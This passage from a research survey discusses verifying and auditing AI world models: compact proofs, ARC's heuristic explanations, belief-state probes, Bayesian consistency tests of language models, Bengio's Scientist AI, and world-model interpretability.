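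Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically, using a *crosscoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and limits how far the crosscoder's description can be from the truth:

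$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l$$

The number $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can multiply a difference in its input. If every layer could triple a difference and added one unit of new error, the limit on the total error would be 1, 4, 13 and 40 after the first four layers.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The limits were informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate each neuron. In the model's second layer, keeping only the dominant features preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the description easier to use in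 a proof, but the error is still too large for a proof about the whole model.

Other projects prove narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares a *circuit*, the part of a network that performs some task, with a short reference program. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, either confirms that the two make the same decision on every input in a stated range or returns a counterexample. This comes closest to verifying an implicit world model, since the reference program could in principle encode the rules of a game. But the paper applies the method only to individual circuits, not to whole language models.

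*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism found on one input remains in place when the input changes slightly. It reaches four layers on a synthetic transformer, and its case study uses a network with 1,218 parameters. It does not cover replacing one token with another, which is how text normally changes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that compact proofs and proofs about circuits still work only on small models.

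### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs but does not expect them to scale. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof has to rule out every way the network's parts might interact. Proving that things are unrelated is often very hard. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, but nobody has proved it.

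ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that parts of a calculation are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating one in ten, then changing the estimate if someone finds a pattern. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives a first definition of a program that would reason this way, but leaves open whether any program can meet all the definition's requirements. When ARC applied the idea to the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the estimated accuracy was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits were. Unlike a proven lower limit, though, an estimate can be too high.

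ARC measures the quality of an explanation by adding up surprise, in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs:

1. With no explanation, each output could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, and $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106$ bits of surprise remain, for a total of 107.
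3. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing all the matching gates costs 23 bits, and no surprise remains.

The last explanation is also a proof, but the method can reward explanations that aren't proofs. ARC hopes to search for good explanations automatically, by training them much as networks are trained.

For safety, the estimates matter most where testing fails. If a network does something catastrophic once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore sets the goal of estimating such probabilities from a network's structure far better than random testing can.

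ARC has achieved this for some untrained networks with random weights. The method in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times smaller than random testing could detect, with an error below 30%.

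These networks have about 330,000 weights, but the method relies on the weights being random. Training creates the kind of connection between parts that the method ignores. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters, and ARC would consider even matching random testing on that network a major breakthrough.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads ARC again, describes its research as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Currently, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematics problem is to run it and count. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going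 to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

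## Whether probabilistic representations are enough

ARC turned to estimates because proofs about large networks look out of reach. People could make a similar move with a system's knowledge. If nobody can write a full model of the world or prove one correct, perhaps it is enough to read a system's probabilities and check those. The case for this has four premises:

1. A system that predicts well has belief states, which give a probability to each hidden state of the world.
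2. Training brings systems close to good prediction.
3. People can read belief states from a system's activations.
4. People can check the beliefs they have read.

If all four hold, auditors can check what a system knows without having an explicit world model.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is Simplex's hypothesis about next-token predictors. A transformer need not store a full belief state at any one position, but this mainly makes the belief harder to find. A more serious objection is that prediction requires a belief only if the belief affects the odds of later tokens. If a drug has a side effect that nobody has noticed, everything written about the drug would be the same without it, so even a perfect predictor of text does not need to represent whether the side effect exists.

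The second premise is true of average performance, which can hide errors in particular cases. Simplex gives the example of 29 coins, whose chances of heads rise in equal steps from 1/30 to 29/30. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. An ideal predictor starts by giving heads a 50% chance. If the first flip is heads, it raises that to about 66%, because the coin is now more likely to be one that favours heads. This is the right response to the evidence, but if the coin is fair, the prediction has become worse. Simplex found the same temporary worsening in trained networks. Average performance is also a poor guide to accuracy on rare subjects, and post-training rewards something other than prediction.

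Experiments support the third premise in small networks, but the one broad search in natural text did not confirm any belief states. Some processes may have no compact belief to find. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences governed by hidden variables. In most of their experiments, the activations settled into a stable pattern for each value of the variable. The exception was an experiment with balanced brackets scattered among random digits. No short summary of that text is enough to predict what follows, and the usual methods for finding such patterns failed. Computer code also contains nested brackets, so the problem may also occur in real data.

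The fourth premise is the weakest. People can measure calibration only on questions they can settle, and an auditor may care most about the others. It is possible to check whether beliefs agree with one another without knowing the answers, but consistent beliefs can still be false.

### Beliefs about text and beliefs about the world

The hidden states a text predictor has to infer are those of whatever produced the text. Simplex describes training data as a mixture of sources, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Python code, so a predictor has to infer both which source produced the text and what state that source is in. The sources can also be personas, so a prompt's tone may lead a model to assign more probability to the kind of person who writes that way. Simplex wants to describe such features as the network represents them, which may differ from how people would describe them.

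Many of these hidden states concern writers. A model can represent how likely a writer is to repeat a medical myth without representing how likely the myth is to be true.

The best reply is that facts explain a lot of text. When thousands of people describe the same storm, they agree about the damage because it happened, so a single belief about the storm helps a model predict all their accounts. The role-play experiments also suggest that a model can represent its own answer separately from its character's. Models therefore probably have beliefs about the world as well as about writers. But this gives no assurance that a model's beliefs about the world are true where all the writers are wrong, because predicting their text then rewards only the belief about what they will write.

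### One set of observations, many hidden worlds

Even a system that learns from the world directly may be unable to tell which hidden structure produces its observations. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study this problem in *AI in a vat* because they want to test AI agents in simulated worlds that take little compute to run. They define an agent's *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. They call any hidden process that produces those probabilities a world model.

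Suppose a robot deals cards from a shuffled deck and sees only whether each card is red or black. One world model contains the order of all 52 cards, which has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possibilities. Another contains only the number of red and black cards left, which has at most 729 possibilities. Both give the same probability for every sequence of colours, so the robot's observations can't favour either model. But only the first model can represent whether the next card is the queen of spades.

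One of their theorems helps the case for reading beliefs. A world model is *predictive* if its states contain no information about the future beyond what the past provides. Rosas and colleagues prove that all predictive models of the same interface reduce to a single model once one merges states with identical consequences. In the card example, this is the model that counts colours. Two perfect predictors with the same observations must therefore agree about everything those observations can reveal. This gives an auditor a single model to look for, although that model may not contain the fact the auditor wants.

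The smallest models may be impossible to interpret. Rosas and colleagues show that a model can often be made even smaller if its hidden states are allowed negative "probabilities". For example, suppose a three-sided coin has values of 60%, 50% and −10%. Someone who cannot tell the third side from the first sees a fair coin, and someone who cannot tell the third from the second sees a 60–40 coin. Everything either person observes has an ordinary probability, but nobody could run the hidden process by drawing its states at random.

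Neural networks do learn representations that go beyond ordinary probabilities over hidden states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on a process called the Bloch Walk, which emits four tokens. A single quantum bit could generate it, but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The ideal predictor's knowledge can be represented as a point in a disc. At the centre, each token has a probability of 25%. Each token is most likely at a different point on the edge, where its probability is about 32%. In the triangle for Mess3, the simple three-state process, each corner stood for certainty about one hidden state. A disc has no corners, so its points can't be read as probabilities over a finite list of hidden states.

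The networks ran on ordinary computers and learned by next-token prediction, yet a linear map from their activations recovered the disc. The similarities between histories matched the theory with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42–0.56 for a conventional approximation that used only the last three tokens. Riechers and colleagues obtained similar results for a process that no finite quantum system could generate.

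The researchers point out that the vectors their networks represent always correspond to probabilities for future observations, but not always to probabilities for hidden states. An auditor could therefore score a network's forecasts, but the network might not contain a list of possible worlds with a probability for each. The researchers chose these processes for their unusual structure, and it is unknown how much ordinary text resembles them.

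A system that only observes also has trouble telling causes from correlations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example of 500 batteries, some charged slowly and some quickly. Of the slowly charged ones, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But technicians mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which last longer anyway. After adjusting for this, Potash calculates that if every battery were charged slowly, 52.6% would keep most of their capacity. Suppose instead that the records listed each battery's temperature in place of its production line, with the same counts, and that slow charging changed the temperature. The right answer would then be 59.8%. The two situations produce identical records, so a perfect predictor of the records need not distinguish them.

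Ordinary text is more informative than a table of batteries because it includes experiments and explanations. Potash gave seven language models questions of this kind, with the causal assumptions stated. On one item, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the observed rate instead of the adjusted one, although they had correctly stated all the numbers they needed. Otherwise, the models' direct answers almost exactly matched the adjusted rates implied by their other answers.

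### When every hypothesis is wrong

A system can apply Bayes' rule without error and become certain of something false, if the truth is not among its hypotheses. Suppose a system assumes that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, when the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are

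$$3^{55-45} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

The system is now almost certain that the coin is biased, and gives the next head a probability of 75%. More flips won't fix this, because if tails later lead by ten, the system will be just as certain of the opposite bias.

A probe could read this belief perfectly, and the belief would pass any consistency test. An auditor could find the error by watching more flips, because events the system gives a 75% chance would happen only half the time. For a decision that arises only once, there may be no record of repeated outcomes to check.

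One remedy is to give the system a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It might put the chance of heads between 25% and 75%, and judge each choice by the worst case in that range. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. A system that puts the chance of heads at 75% values the ticket at 75p and buys it, losing 10p on average. A system using the range turns it down because the ticket might be worth only 25p. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for modelling pedestrians follows the same principle, since it lists what a person might do without assigning probabilities.

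Sets of probabilities also have drawbacks. The range must still contain the truth, and a system with wide ranges will turn down many good options. Sets are also harder to score, because a system that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would never be wrong. A fair scoring rule therefore has to penalise wide ranges as well as mistaken ones.

Trained networks do not always behave like a Bayesian with a fixed list of hypotheses. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned from the rolls of a finite set of biased dice. When the rolls came from a die in the set, the activations were close to a mixture of the directions for the training dice, weighted by their correct probabilities. If the set was varied enough, the networks could also predict the rolls of new dice from how often each number had come up so far. They represented this information in a part of the activations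 nearly perpendicular to those directions. Such a network can avoid the false certainty of the coin example, but a probe fitted only to familiar dice could miss the information the network uses for new ones.

### Whether language models' beliefs are consistent

An ideal Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Suppose a drug has helped six of eight patients, and a doctor began with no view on how well it works. Under the standard Bayesian calculation, the chance that it helps the next patient is (6+1)/(8+2), or 70%. If it does, the estimate rises to 8/11, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 7/11. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

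$$0.7 \times \tfrac{8}{11} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

Merely imagining the next patient therefore doesn't change the estimate, which is called the *martingale property*. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why it matters with the example of a company that, halfway through a drug trial, has a language model generate the remaining patients and uses the results to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as the generated patients are added to its input, those patients are affecting the predictions as if they were new evidence.

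Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 sequences of random data and let them continue. After 50 coin flips, most models satisfied the martingale property for another 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. When the continuation was 100 flips long, they violated it more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models do not learn from prompts in a Bayesian way. They also note that even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long sequence, so the failures on short sequences are stronger evidence.

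Several later papers suggest that the departures are real but limited. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. On average, its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained for Bayesian prediction, so early drift does not by itself distinguish language models from systems designed to be Bayesian.

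Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it violates Bayesian rules, instead of treating the violation as a refutation. The transformers they studied changed their predictions when the same examples came in a different order, which an ideal Bayesian would not do. The models' predictions were still closer to the Bayesian answer than to the answer from fitting only the observed data, especially with few examples. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares pretrained models from five families and finds that larger and more capable ones update more consistently.

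An auditor therefore needs to know how large a model's inconsistencies are and whether removing them makes its beliefs more accurate, not just whether the model is Bayesian. Removing inconsistencies does not always have that effect. When Kim and colleagues put five of the model's independent answers into the prompt, its beliefs drifted less and the share of questions it answered correctly on a test of common sense rose from 50% to 78%. But its calibration error on that test also rose, from 0.127 to 0.197.

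Consistency tests are still useful because they don't require knowing the correct answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for stubbornness by measuring whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which that belief will change. If a model tends to become more confident when it starts above 50%, something other than the evidence is driving the change.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use betting to measure inconsistency. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 55% chance that it won't, and will buy bets that pay £1 at those prices. Someone who sells it both bets collects £1.15 and pays out £1, for a guaranteed profit of 15p. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest such profit from models' forecasts about stock returns, and found substantial inconsistency. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the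 profit ten times as large. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because if an irrelevant detail changes the probability, it is unclear which number the auditor should check.

### Why an explicit model still needs probabilities

Explicit world models need probabilities too. A bridge player who knows every rule of the game may still not know who holds the queen of spades. Outside games, the rules themselves are often uncertain. When several theories fit the evidence, choosing one and proving things about it gives a false sense of security. Keeping all the plausible theories, with a probability for each, is more honest, as in the second level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models.

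A distribution over readable theories is also easier to check than a probability alone. Anyone can examine each theory, work out what it predicts and recalculate its probability when new data arrive. In the battery example, the records show a cause of slow charging under one theory and an effect of it under the other. An engineer who saw both theories could find out which is right by assigning chargers at random, whereas a single forecast of 55% would not indicate what to test.

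### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is the most developed proposal for such a system. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a safer path than superintelligent agents, and his organisation LawZero is working on it. Their *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes two components. The *Predictor* assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, and is trained to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign given the data. The *Explainer* proposes a small set of statements that might explain the matter in question, and can also propose how they depend on one another. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these statements.

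The system can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, just as a next-token predictor can average over hidden states. In one of Potash's examples, the question is whether a textile plant will close. One of the sources reporting on it is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Given its record, the chance that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful, and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. Averaging gives

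$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

so the direct answer should also be 30.7%. Scientist AI's training penalises disagreements of this kind, and Potash notes that only the correct Bayesian probabilities minimise the training objective.

The design addresses several of the earlier difficulties, because statements in ordinary language are closer to what people care about than the hidden states of a text-producing process, and people can read the explanations behind an answer. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* counts a Predictor as accurate only if it is right about the intended interpretation of each statement. Getting the Predictor to interpret "the diamond is safe" as people do is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer can also sample many sets of explanations without ever proposing the true one, in which case the average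 may be as misleading as the belief about the coin.

Potash tested how close existing language models come to this kind of consistency without special training. He asked seven models for each probability in a separate conversation, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when he reworded the questions, so asking again would not remove them. Models that reasoned longer were not more consistent.

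In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two answers was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. An auditor could therefore use the gap to find unreliable answers without knowing the truth. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be right.

The averages were no more reliable than the direct answers. They were closer to the truth in 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. This does not show that Scientist AI would fail, since nobody had trained these models for the task. But the test was easier in one respect than what Scientist AI would face, because Potash supplied the possible explanations, whereas the Explainer would have to find them.

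### Reading the world model first

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers should learn to read an AI system's world model before trying to read its goals or plans. Its main reason is that people care about things such as human welfare, but developers can usually train a system only on what they can measure. If developers could find the right concept inside the world model, they could train the system to pursue it. They could also keep the world model, discard the rest of the system and train a new decision-making component to use it.

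The essay gives two arguments that this is achievable. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries, such as "tree", more natural than others, so different minds will tend to arrive at the same concepts. The second is that a system's planner and other parts all need to look things up in the world model, so the model should store its concepts in a consistent format. Researchers who deciphered that format could read all of the concepts.

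Reading a world model in this sense involves reading probabilities, because the essay defines the world model as something equivalent to a Bayesian posterior over the parts of the world that matter for the system's decisions. The essay also predicts that the model's basic units will be probability distributions, such as a distribution over the shapes a tree can have.

The essay acknowledges evidence against a unified world model. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change appeared in its answers about the tower but not in its answers about Rome. The essay suggests that researchers may have missed the unified model, or that a system may form one only when it becomes more capable. Both explanations are possible, but they make the claim that AI systems form a unified model hard to refute with present systems. The Othello network is another reason for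 doubt, because it encodes a short list of rules as many special cases.

Commenters on the essay mainly dispute that being able to read a system's concepts would let researchers find the right goals. One points out that the same world can be divided up in many ways. Depending on its training, a system might contain several slightly different versions of a human concept, or none, so researchers could not count on finding good goals in any finished system. Another notes that even if natural abstractions exist, the system has to learn them and people have to be able to understand them, which seems likely for trees and dogs but is not guaranteed for everything. A third is optimistic about finding concepts such as chairs but pessimistic about finding human values. The author concedes that "human values" may be too muddled to find, but expects a target such as doing what people mean to be more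 definite.

Rosas and colleagues' theorem gives the hypothesis some support by showing that perfect predictors with the same observations share a single minimal model. But people and AI systems observe different things, and neither predicts perfectly. The theorem is also about which histories a predictor must tell apart, and it doesn't show whether the resulting states would correspond to anything people have a word for.
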